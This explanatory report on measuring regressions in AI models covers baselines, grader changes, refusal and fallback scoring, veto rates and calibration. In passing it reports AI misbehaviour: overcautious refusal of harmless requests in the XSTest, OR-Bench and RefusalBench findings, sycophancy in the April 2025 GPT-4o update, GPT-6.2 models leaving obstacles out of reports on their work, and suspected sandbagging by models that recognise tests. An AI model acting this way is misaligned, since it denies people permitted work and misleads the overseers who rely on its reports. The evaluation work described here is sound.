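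A test that finds no significant fall in score has not shown that the model is as good as before, a point Liu and colleagues make about quality checks in general. If the test is small enough, no fall will be significant, however large. To show that a model is no worse, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable and then rule out anything larger.

GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on the prompt injection test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about 18 times the earlier rate. thezvi thinks the test can't have been realistic if GPT-5.4 Thinking scored that high, and expects GPT-5.5 to be similar to its predecessor or modestly worse in practice.

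Unlike the other tests, OpenAI uses the protein test to look for a dangerous ability, so someone worried about biological weapons would welcome the fall, even if a biologist might regret it. Both scores are far below the 50% at which OpenAI would become concerned, so the fall matters little in practice to either.

OpenAI handled three suspicious results in the card in different ways:

- It investigated the fall on hateful content and concluded that the grader had been at fault. Users had asked the model to translate text containing hateful material, which OpenAI's policy allows.
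- It found more fabricated facts in replies to requests that resembled ordinary use. It suspects false positives, because the process that removes personal details from real conversations may have affected the two models differently. thezvi's review also applied this explanation to the rise in overconfident answers, but the card offers it only for fabricated facts. OpenAI had not yet checked it, and thezvi argues that a developer should assume the worst until it has.
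- It inspected falls in two health-related tests of whether a monitoring model can tell, from GPT-5.5's written reasoning, what information the model relied on. It concluded that both falls were genuine. In one test, GPT-5.5 wrote warily about a patient's self-diagnosis and yet was more likely to adopt it as the final answer.

The third case makes the explanation for hateful content more believable, because OpenAI investigated a bad result there and accepted it. But a faulty grader can also raise a score, so a developer that investigates only falling scores will correct false regressions and miss false improvements.

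OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, also reports regressions in two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting jailbreaks in early tests, and both more often failed to mention obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI responded to the first problem by adjusting what the models refuse and is investigating the second.

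The GPT-6.2 models are also less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work by researchers with ordinary access. OpenAI attributes this to tighter restrictions. GPT-6.2 Astra is, however, much better than GPT-6 Astra at exploiting software flaws. In an internal test on browser vulnerabilities, it ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for the older model.

thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that scores fell slightly on one group of biology tests, and worries that the model may have recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose. There is no direct evidence of that for the biology scores, but OpenAI did report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested.

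### Changed graders

A new scoring rule can create a regression or remove one without any change to the models. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI revised how it scores HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Longer answers had tended to score higher, so OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for answers shorter than that. The card gives both versions of the score:

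| HealthBench | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the length adjustment | 63.1 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| After the length adjustment | 57.7 | 50.9 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Average length in characters | 2,904 | 4,222 | 2,645 | 2,275 | 2,313 |

GPT-5.1 scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5 before the adjustment for answer length but 6.8 points lower after it, because its answers were almost 50% longer. Comparing GPT-5.5's adjusted score of 56.5 with GPT-5.1's unadjusted 64.2 would suggest a large regression, but GPT-5.5 is 5.6 points ahead when both scores are adjusted. OpenAI avoided this mistake by recalculating the older models' scores and warning that they may differ from those in earlier cards.

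The financial questions that Liu and colleagues examined show the same effect on a smaller scale. In the larger set of records, an attempt to fix the new agent raised its score by one point under a strict scoring rule but lowered it by about 0.7 points under another.

A developer's choice of test questions can also hide losses. To measure factual errors, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users of its earlier models had reported a mistake. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct. But as thezvi points out, a test made of existing failures gives any new model a small advantage. A new model can't score lower than an old one that failed every question.

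### The choice of baseline

Whether HealthBench shows a regression also depends on which older model is used for comparison. After the length adjustment, GPT-5.5 scores 2.5 points higher than GPT-5.4 but 1.2 points lower than GPT-5. On the hard version of the test, it scores 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.4 and 3.2 points lower than GPT-5. The immediate predecessor is the natural baseline for someone about to upgrade from it. But if each model is compared only with its predecessor, small losses can add up over several releases without any single release looking bad. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping one fixed reference for this reason.

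The older model may change after its release. OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models for each new card, so the GPT-5.4 Thinking in the GPT-5.5 card may not behave exactly like the version customers first received. This comparison is fair to someone choosing between the two models today, but it can hide a decline in the older model since its launch.

A new model sometimes has no obvious predecessor. OpenAI never released a GPT-5.4 Instant, so the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* sensibly uses GPT-5.3 Instant as its main baseline. Naming one baseline for the whole card makes it harder to pick a different one for each test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi accuses Google of doing that in its safety report, by comparing the new model sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro so that it always wins. The clearest case, according to thezvi, is sycophancy, the tendency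 to tell users what they want to hear. Developers can have innocent reasons to switch baselines, such as a missing result for one of the older models, but a table with both older models in every row would remove the doubt.

A cheaper version of the old model also makes a weak baseline. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with more computing power for each answer, and some charts in the card show it well ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking. thezvi objects that those charts leave out GPT-5.4 Pro. Without it, a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from the extra computing power, and customers who pay for GPT-5.4 Pro can't tell whether they would lose anything by switching.

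Comparison with a competitor helps a buyer choose between companies, but it says little about regressions, since a model can beat its rival and still be worse than its own predecessor. The two companies may also have run the same benchmark under different conditions, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) note in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can choose a sound baseline and still miss a regression if it has no test for what got worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version,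 which took about a day.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's usual automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the existing version. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive reaction from users, and later called that decision wrong.

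The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, and it believes they probably made the model more agreeable. The same preference could therefore influence both the training and the trial meant to check it. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

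The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Detecting this would have required testing the combined update for sycophancy.

OpenAI afterwards began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to list known limitations when it announces smaller updates. It had made no effort to announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

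## Refusals and vetoes: how declined and blocked work enters the score

The scoring rule for the two invented models gives a refusal no points, the same as a wrong answer. A tester could reasonably have scored the old model's 50 refusals and the new model's 100 differently, which would have made the announced improvement almost twice as large.

### Three scores from the same answers

Let R be the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and D the number of questions the model declined.

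| Treatment of refusals | Formula | Old model | New model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | R / (R + W + D) | 70.0% | 76.0% | 6.0 |
| Left out | R / (R + W) | 73.7% | 84.4% | 10.8 |
| Counted as right | (R + D) / (R + W + D) | 75.0% | 86.0% | 11.0 |

The gains are calculated from the unrounded scores. A customer who wants to know how often the model will answer a question correctly needs the 76.0%. The 84.4% measures the model's accuracy on the questions it answers, which matters to someone who can take the refused questions elsewhere. The 86.0% is an upper bound on ability, because it assumes the model would have answered every refused question correctly.

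The 76.0% is also the lower bound on the new model's ability, since it might have failed all 100 questions it refused. Its ability on this test is therefore between 76% and 86%, and the old model's is between 70% and 75%. The ranges don't overlap, so the new model is more able on these questions, regardless of how it would have answered the ones it refused.

Leaving refusals out lets a model raise its score by refusing more. If the new model had also refused the 140 questions it got wrong, it would have scored 100%. The two scores also cover different questions, 950 for the old model and 900 for the new one. Filters tend to act on particular subjects, and if those subjects are harder than average, the model that refuses more gets an easier test. A fairer comparison of skill uses only the questions both models answered.

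Some or all of the new model's 60 regressions could also be refusals. If all of them were, the test would provide no evidence that the model had lost ability, and the developer would only need to adjust a policy or a filter.

Evaluators can account for refusals only if the test harness records them separately. According to *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's test harness, Inspect, a refusal typically scores zero by default, so it looks the same as a genuine failure. Testers can make Inspect report an error instead.

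Retries can also change the recorded refusal rate. One of Inspect's ready-made agents tries up to three more times after a refusal, while another stops at the first. If a model refused a certain request half the time, and each attempt were independent, the recorded rate could be 50% with the second agent but about 6% with the first, because all four attempts would have to be refused. A filter that always reacts the same way to the same text would give the same rate with both agents.

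### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Scoring refusals as failures is a more serious mistake when a test measures dangerous abilities. A model that refuses every question about making a biological weapon gets the same zero as a model that knows nothing about biology. A developer who relied on that zero could release a model that has dangerous knowledge and only a filter to block it. The filter might fail, or the developer might later relax it for some customers.

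Testers therefore reduce the safeguards to get a result close to the upper bound. They may switch off the filters or use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test how well the model could assist influence campaigns, because the finished model refused to help. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.8 as somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests "when operating without safeguards".

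A score from a test run without safeguards doesn't describe what customers get. Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the reported cybersecurity tests. Fable 5.1 has safeguards designed to block risky cybersecurity exchanges, so its users can't count on the same results. To judge the risk of the released product, a tester has to rerun the test with the safeguards on.

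The same gap can appear in an ordinary coding benchmark. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that in June 2026 Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on ProgramBench, compared with 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but its filters blocked the tasks, so someone who bought it because of the Mythos score would have got none of the improvement.

### Fallback to another model

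Some systems pass a blocked request to another model, usually an older or less capable one, instead of refusing it. This is called fallback, and Anthropic introduced it with Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how it worked at launch. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, checked each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Customers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had switched fallback on.

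Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic originally planned to lower the quality of Fable 5's answers on advanced AI development without telling the user. Testers could not have corrected a benchmark score for this, because the weakened answers would have looked like the model's best. After an outcry, Anthropic changed its mind and revised the system card to describe a safeguard that triggers fallback to an Opus model.

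Even visible fallback can change a score substantially. Suppose the invented developer sends the new model's 100 refused questions to the old model. The old model was right on 60 questions that the new one missed, so fallback can add anywhere from 0 to 60 correct answers, for a combined score between 76% and 82%. The announced gain could double from 6 points to 12 without any improvement in the new model.

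Artificial Analysis (2026) counts fallback answers in the score. When it tested Fable 5 before the launch, the system fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly scientific questions. Anthropic had said fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures are compatible because a benchmark contains more hard science than ordinary use does, and a session may contain many requests.

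On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of second-place Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions as Fable 5's fallback. If Opus 4.8 got those questions right at its usual rate of about 46%, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points. If it got all of them right, Fable 5 earned only 44 points itself, less than Opus 4.8's own score. The true contribution is probably nearer 4 points than 9, but it can't be determined from the published score.

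In a leaderboard entry such as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)", "max" is the reasoning effort. If Artificial Analysis scored this entry as it scored Fable 5, the result reflects Opus 5.5, its filters and the model that stood in for it. The score would then fairly describe the product for customers who leave fallback on, but it wouldn't measure what Opus 5.5 can do alone. The cost would also include the stand-in model's calls, just as the roughly $2,200 that Artificial Analysis spent on running Fable 5 through Humanity's Last Exam included calls to Opus 4.8.

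Artificial Analysis also switched from measuring fallback by share of tasks to measuring it by share of output tokens. Fallback models handled 8% of tasks for Claude Fable 5, and they produced about 4% of output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These figures don't show that fallback halved, because an older fallback model that answers briefly could handle 8% of the tasks and produce 4% of the tokens.

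Developers without a fallback may be at a disadvantage. When a rival's filter refuses a question, the rival gets no credit for it, while Anthropic can still get credit for its older model's answer. Artificial Analysis notes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores may fall if every available interface to a commercial model blocks a question, but it calls the effect immaterial.

### Scores with and without the fallback's help

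Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic work, publishes enough to separate the two. In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), it explained that it had switched fallback on because the model refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. It then recalculated scores with every fallback counted as a failure. It did the same for later models in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and a page on Claude Opus 5 (2026). The figures for Fable 5 below come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

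| Model | Test | Fallback answers counted | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.64% | 81.27% |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1 | Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Fable 5's overall score barely changes, but its rank on GPQA Diamond falls from second to 94th. The overall index doesn't show how different the product is for a chemist and a lawyer.

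Fable 5 ranked lower because of its filters, not because it was bad at science. Opus 4.8 added 37.6 points, so it must have answered at least 37.6% of the questions, leaving at most 62.4% for Fable 5. Fable 5 got 55.56% of all the questions right, which is at least 89% of the ones it answered.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 depends on whether fallback answers count. Fable 5.1 is slightly ahead if they do and 2.2 points behind if they don't. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

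SRE Bench shows how much a score can depend on how fallback is counted. Vals AI reports that 195 of the 262 tasks involved fallback. The percentages correspond to 60 solved tasks (22.9%), of which Fable 5.1 solved 28 without help. Those 28 are 10.7% of all the tasks but 41.8% of the 67 that it handled alone. The 41.8% may overstate its ability, because the tasks that set off the filters could be harder than the rest. The 10.7% is a strict measure, because a single blocked step makes a task "fallback-assisted", even if Fable 5.1 did most of the work.

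Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, compares models on the same subset of tasks. On those that Fable 5 completed without fallback to Opus 4.8, it passed 22.8%, close to the 23.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above the 15.8% of Opus 4.8. On all tasks, the mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 passed 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The Batch reports refusals on about 35% of tasks and a pass rate of 17.6% on the diverted tasks. Those figures would give a combined rate of 21.0% rather than 22.0%, so the published figures are probably not all based on the same count.

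To make any such comparison, the tester has to know which model answered. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs. Inspect now records both the requested model and the one that answered. It can't always record the reason for the switch, because Anthropic's interface doesn't report which kind of filter was responsible once a fallback model has answered. Some entries don't correspond to a new refusal, because after one blocked request the system may send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model.

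The test date also matters, because a developer can adjust a filter without renaming the model. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back with an additional cybersecurity classifier, which flagged more harmless coding requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the returned model scored 54.8% on the software benchmark APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points below its June result but still 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed. The APEX-SWE drop is a regression by the definition in the previous section, even though Mercor attributes it to the new classifier rather than a loss of skill.

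### Why one refusal rate misleads

All the questions in the invented test are harmless, so every refusal is a mistake. Developers also want their models to refuse some requests, and a single refusal rate mixes these correct refusals with the mistaken ones.

Take a balanced set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. One model refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones. Another refuses 50 of each. Both have a refusal rate of 50%, but only one of them can tell the requests apart. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, captures the difference:

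J = refusal rate on requests that should be refused − refusal rate on harmless requests

The careful model has J = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other has J = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as deciding by coin flip. A perfect model would have J = 1, and a model that refused everything or nothing would also have J = 0.

The invented pair has no J, because the test contains no harmful requests. The new model's refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 5% to 10%. If a second test showed that its refusal rate on harmful requests had also risen, from 75% to 90%, J would have gone up from 0.70 to 0.80, and the extra refusals of harmless questions would look like a tradeoff for better protection. If the rate on harmful requests had stayed at 75%, J would have fallen to 0.65, and customers would have had more harmless questions refused without any gain in protection.

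J also has a limitation, because it gives both errors equal weight. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has J = 0.8, and so does a model that refuses all harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. A school might prefer the stricter model and a hospital laboratory the more permissive one, so both need to see the two refusal rates used to calculate J.

Researchers began by measuring refusals of harmless requests. XSTest (2023) used 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten categories. Many of the prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about "killing" a frozen computer program, and XSTest found that models refused safe requests because of such superficial resemblances. OR-Bench (2024) extended this to 80,000 prompts and 32 models, and found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

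Developers sometimes publish both rates. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives Anthropic's figures for that 2025 model, which refused 0.23% of harmless requests and responded acceptably to 99.78% of requests that broke the rules. If those acceptable responses are counted as refusals, J is almost exactly 1. Two earlier models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, refused 0.13% and 0.05% of harmless requests. All these rates depend on how closely the harmless requests resemble forbidden ones, and a test of specialised biology gives very different results.

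### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models for help with protein design in May 2026. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. Within a group, the task stays the same and the target protein changes. The prompts in one group ask for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin on a US government control list ("dual-use", meaning the research can serve both peaceful and harmful ends). A difference in refusals within a group should therefore come from the target, not the type of task.

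The researchers gave each model every prompt five times, with the same general instructions. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1%, about one reply in 705, to 94.6%. The company that made a model predicted refusal, but its country of origin did not. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest, although the interval runs from 6 to 78 after adjusting for the small number of models.

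The refusal rate was a poor guide to judgement. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh in refusal rate. The models with the highest and lowest refusal rates were bound to have a low J. The prompts were divided equally into benign, borderline and dual-use, so the model that refused 94.6% of them must have refused at least 83% of the benign ones, and its J can't exceed 0.17. The model that refused 0.1% refused only one prompt. Even if that was one of the 235 dual-use prompts, its J can't exceed 0.005. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign one would have a refusal rate between 33% and 67%, depending on how many borderline prompts it refused.

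Claude Opus 4.7's J was about 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. If its refusal rate on those prompts stayed level, the entire drop in J came from refusing more benign prompts. A customer told only that the new version was "stricter" might have assumed it was safer.

A count of outright refusals also misses answers that hedge but still help, which 9 of 18 models often gave at the dual-use level. A low refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses nothing. Three models failed to decline even a separate set of 15 prompts that they clearly should have refused.

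The benchmark has only 47 prompts at each risk level, and repeating each prompt five times doesn't add independent prompts. A refusal rate near 50% at one level therefore has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. That is far too small to explain a range from 0.1% to 94.6%, but large enough to make the ranking of models with similar J values unreliable. The prompts also cover only protein design, a small part of biology.

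Three language models judged whether each reply was a refusal, and the majority verdict stood. None of the judges came from a company whose models they judged. When all three disagreed, the strictest label was used, which may have raised the refusal rates a little. Judges rarely struggle to recognise a flat refusal, but the category of hedged help depends much more on their judgment. Of Anthropic's flat refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that they came from Anthropic's filters more than from the model's own reasoning.

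It is less clear which prompts a model should refuse. J rises when a model refuses the dual-use prompts, yet the researchers describe the whole set as legitimate research requests. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of an antidote. A high J therefore shows that a model treats dangerous targets differently from harmless ones, but not that it was right to refuse.

All five researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they say they have encountered these uneven refusals in their own practice. They may well prefer models that refuse less. However, they finalized the prompts before testing any model and published them, so others can check the work.

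Weidener and colleagues repeated 36 of the prompts on five models with four alternatives to the general instructions. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. For models like those three, a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which instructions were used.

The problem persists in later models. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Fable 5.1, its successor, still refused many biological tasks, both harmless and dangerous. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In a typical case, it had already run four commands and generated about 1,900 tokens. These late refusals waste work as well as leaving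 the question unanswered.

### Vetoes in long runs

A veto stops an action the model has proposed. An agent may propose hundreds of actions in one run, so testers need two rates. The rate per action is the share of proposed actions that were vetoed, and the rate per run is the share of runs with at least one veto.

In this invented case, a filter checks 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful:

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
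|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| All actions | 116 | 9,884 | 10,000 |

The veto rate is 116 / 10,000, or 1.16%. A filter that stopped 116 harmless actions and let all 20 harmful ones through would have the same rate. This filter stops 16 of the 20 harmful actions, or 80%, and about 1% of the harmless ones, so its J is 0.79. But only 16 of its 116 vetoes, or 14%, are correct, because harmful actions are so rare that 1% of the harmless ones outnumber them five to one. If half of all actions were harmful and the filter still stopped 80% of those and 1% of the rest, about 99% of its vetoes would be correct.

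A low veto rate is just as ambiguous when a person does the checking. The agent may have proposed nothing objectionable, or the person may have approved everything without reading it.

False vetoes add up over a run. If the filter wrongly stops 1% of actions and each mistake is independent, the chance that a run of 100 actions meets at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

To keep that chance below 5%, the filter could wrongly stop no more than about one action in 2,000. In practice the mistakes may not be independent. The 10,000 actions make up 100 runs, and the 100 false vetoes could all fall in one run or be spread across all of them. The share of runs with a false veto could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%, and we can't calculate it from the rate per action.

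A veto's effect on the capability score depends on what the harness does next. Suppose an agent would complete 80% of its runs without a filter, and 37% of runs have no false veto. If every false veto ends the run as a failure, and vetoes are independent of difficulty, only 0.8 × 0.37, or 29%, of the runs succeed. If the harness reports the veto to the agent and lets it try something else, the score may hardly change. A developer that reports a score with the filter on has to state how the harness handled vetoes.

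Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, measured false alarms on real output. The filter in that study, DonkeyRail, flags an email reply if it resembles earlier messages too closely. It flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 98 of 192 by GPT-6.1 Sol. Xiao did not actually block the replies but calculated what blocking would have done:

| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
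| Tasks completed without the filter, of 192 | 122 | 188 |
| Tasks completed if flagged replies are blocked | 90 | 93 |

If the filter had blocked the replies it flagged, Sol's lead would have shrunk from 66 tasks to 3, and the two models would have looked about equally capable. Half of the tasks required the model to quote a message or reuse a template, and Sol followed those instructions so well that the filter flagged every such reply.

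The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the mixture of tasks. The filter flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgements, so in an office where one reply in ten quoted or reused a text and the rest were acknowledgements, it would flag about 10% of Sol's replies instead of 51%. Xiao tried a stricter threshold, which produced no false alarms on one set of 192 legitimate replies per model, but 15 for Luna and 69 for Sol on a new set with differently worded requests. The false veto rate a developer measures in its own tests may be just as hard to reproduce on a customer's work.

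A developer can decide in advance what share of correct answers a filter may block. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, did this for a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Some of the questions have no valid answer, and the filter replaces the model's choice with "none of the above" when it classifies a question as unanswerable. Zhang used a separate set of questions to choose a threshold that kept the share of correct answers replaced within the limit, then counted how many correct answers the filter replaced on 5,626 answerable questions.

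| Threshold | Right answers lost | Unanswerable questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 54.6% |
| No losses allowed when setting the threshold | 0 | 61.9% |
| Losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 8 | 74.1% |
| Default setting | 298 | 92.2% |

The default setting has the best result in the last column, but it removes correct answers to about 5% of the answerable questions (298). With the 0.5% limit, the filter scores 18 points lower on the unanswerable questions and removes 8 correct answers. It removed none on a further 912 answerable questions about images the project had not used before.

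## Calibration error and credit for "I don't know"

The old invented model answered 950 of the 1,000 questions and the new one answered 900. A user who can't check every answer would like to know which ones to trust. Suppose the harness also asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, and each model used only three confidence levels:

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
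|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 500 | 445 | 89% | +1 |
| Old | 65% | 300 | 189 | 63% | +2 |
| Old | 45% | 150 | 66 | 44% | +1 |
| New | 95% | 600 | 552 | 92% | +3 |
| New | 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% | +10 |
| New | 60% | 100 | 68 | 68% | −8 |

The old model is well calibrated, since its confidence is always within two percentage points of its accuracy. The new model is more accurate overall, but only 70% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct.

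### How testers obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask the agent for it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had each agent rate its own confidence after it finished a task. This works with any model, but the rating is generated text, and a differently worded request may produce a different number.

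Testers can also measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of "B" can serve as its confidence in B. Testers can use this method only if the developer discloses the probabilities. It works badly for open-ended questions, because a model may divide its probability among "1912", "in 1912" and "It was 1912", which are all the same answer.

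Testers can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers mean the same thing, the confidence is 70%. This costs ten times as much as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%. Ravikumar (2026) wants each benchmark to specify how it measures confidence, because the choice of method affects the result (*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a preprint on how benchmarks should treat abstention).

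### Measures of calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. With n answers in a bin, N answers in total, average confidence c and share right a,

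ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N) × |a₂ − c₂| + …

The old model's calibration error is (500 × 1 + 300 × 2 + 150 × 1) / 950, or 1.3 points. The new model's is (600 × 3 + 200 × 10 + 100 × 8) / 900, or 5.1 points. Accuracy rose from 70% to 76% while the calibration error almost quadrupled.

Root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. It is 1.4 points for the old model and 5.9 for the new one.

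Even a perfectly calibrated model that stated the old model's confidences would have an ECE of about 1.8 points on average on this test, because the share of correct answers in each bin varies by chance and ECE counts gaps in both directions as errors. The old model's 1.3 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. With the new model's confidences, chance alone would give about 1.4 points, so most of its 5.1 is probably real miscalibration. The 8-point gap at 60% is the weakest evidence, since that bin has only 100 answers and a standard error of 4.9 points.

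The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer, the tester squares the difference between the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. An answer at 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right, which makes the Brier score a "proper scoring rule".

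The new model has a better (lower) Brier score than the old model, 0.123 compared with 0.164, but its calibration error is worse. The two results differ because the Brier score also improves when a model is right more often.

### The choice of bins

Merging the new model's 80% and 60% bins would give 300 answers with an average confidence of 73.3% and an accuracy of 69.3%, a gap of 4 points. The model's ECE would fall from 5.1 to 3.3 because its overconfidence at 80% would partly cancel its underconfidence at 60%. The old model's ECE would stay at 1.3 under any merging because it is slightly overconfident in every bin. Merging bins can lower an ECE but never raise it, so a developer that wants a low figure has a reason to use few bins. Ravikumar asks leaderboards to state the binning method or show that the result holds under several methods.

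Errors can also cancel within a single bin. Suppose the old model's 500 answers at 90% confidence were half history and half law, and it got 245 of the 250 history answers right (98%) but only 200 of the 250 law answers (80%). Overall accuracy in the bin would be 89%, still only one point off, but a lawyer who relied on the 90% would overestimate the model's accuracy on legal questions by ten points.

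Finally, a model that answers only the easy questions and declines the rest may look better calibrated for that reason alone. Ravikumar therefore considers two models' calibration figures strictly comparable only if both answered the same share of the questions.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The old model got 73.7% of its 950 answers right. If it had stated 73.7% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, better than its actual 1.3, but its confidence would have been useless for finding the errors. Someone who rechecked the 450 answers to which it actually gave 65% or 45% confidence would catch 195 of the 250 errors, compared with about 118 from rechecking 450 answers at random.

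Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, and one that separates the answers perfectly scores 1. The old model scores 0.73 and the new one 0.69, so the new model's confidence is also slightly less useful for telling which answers are wrong.

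AUROC helps explain the Brier scores. If the old model always stated its average accuracy as its confidence, its Brier score would be 0.194. Its actual confidences reduce that by 15%, to 0.164. If the new model always stated its average accuracy, 84.4%, its score would be 0.131, and its actual confidences reduce that by only 6%, to 0.123. The new model would therefore have scored better than the old one even with an uninformative, constant confidence. A developer that reports a Brier score should report the score for a constant confidence too.

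### Right-or-wrong scoring and guessing

A model could say "I don't know" when its confidence in an answer is low. On an ordinary benchmark, that earns nothing, while an answer with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. Guessing is therefore the better strategy, even when the chance of being right is only 1%.

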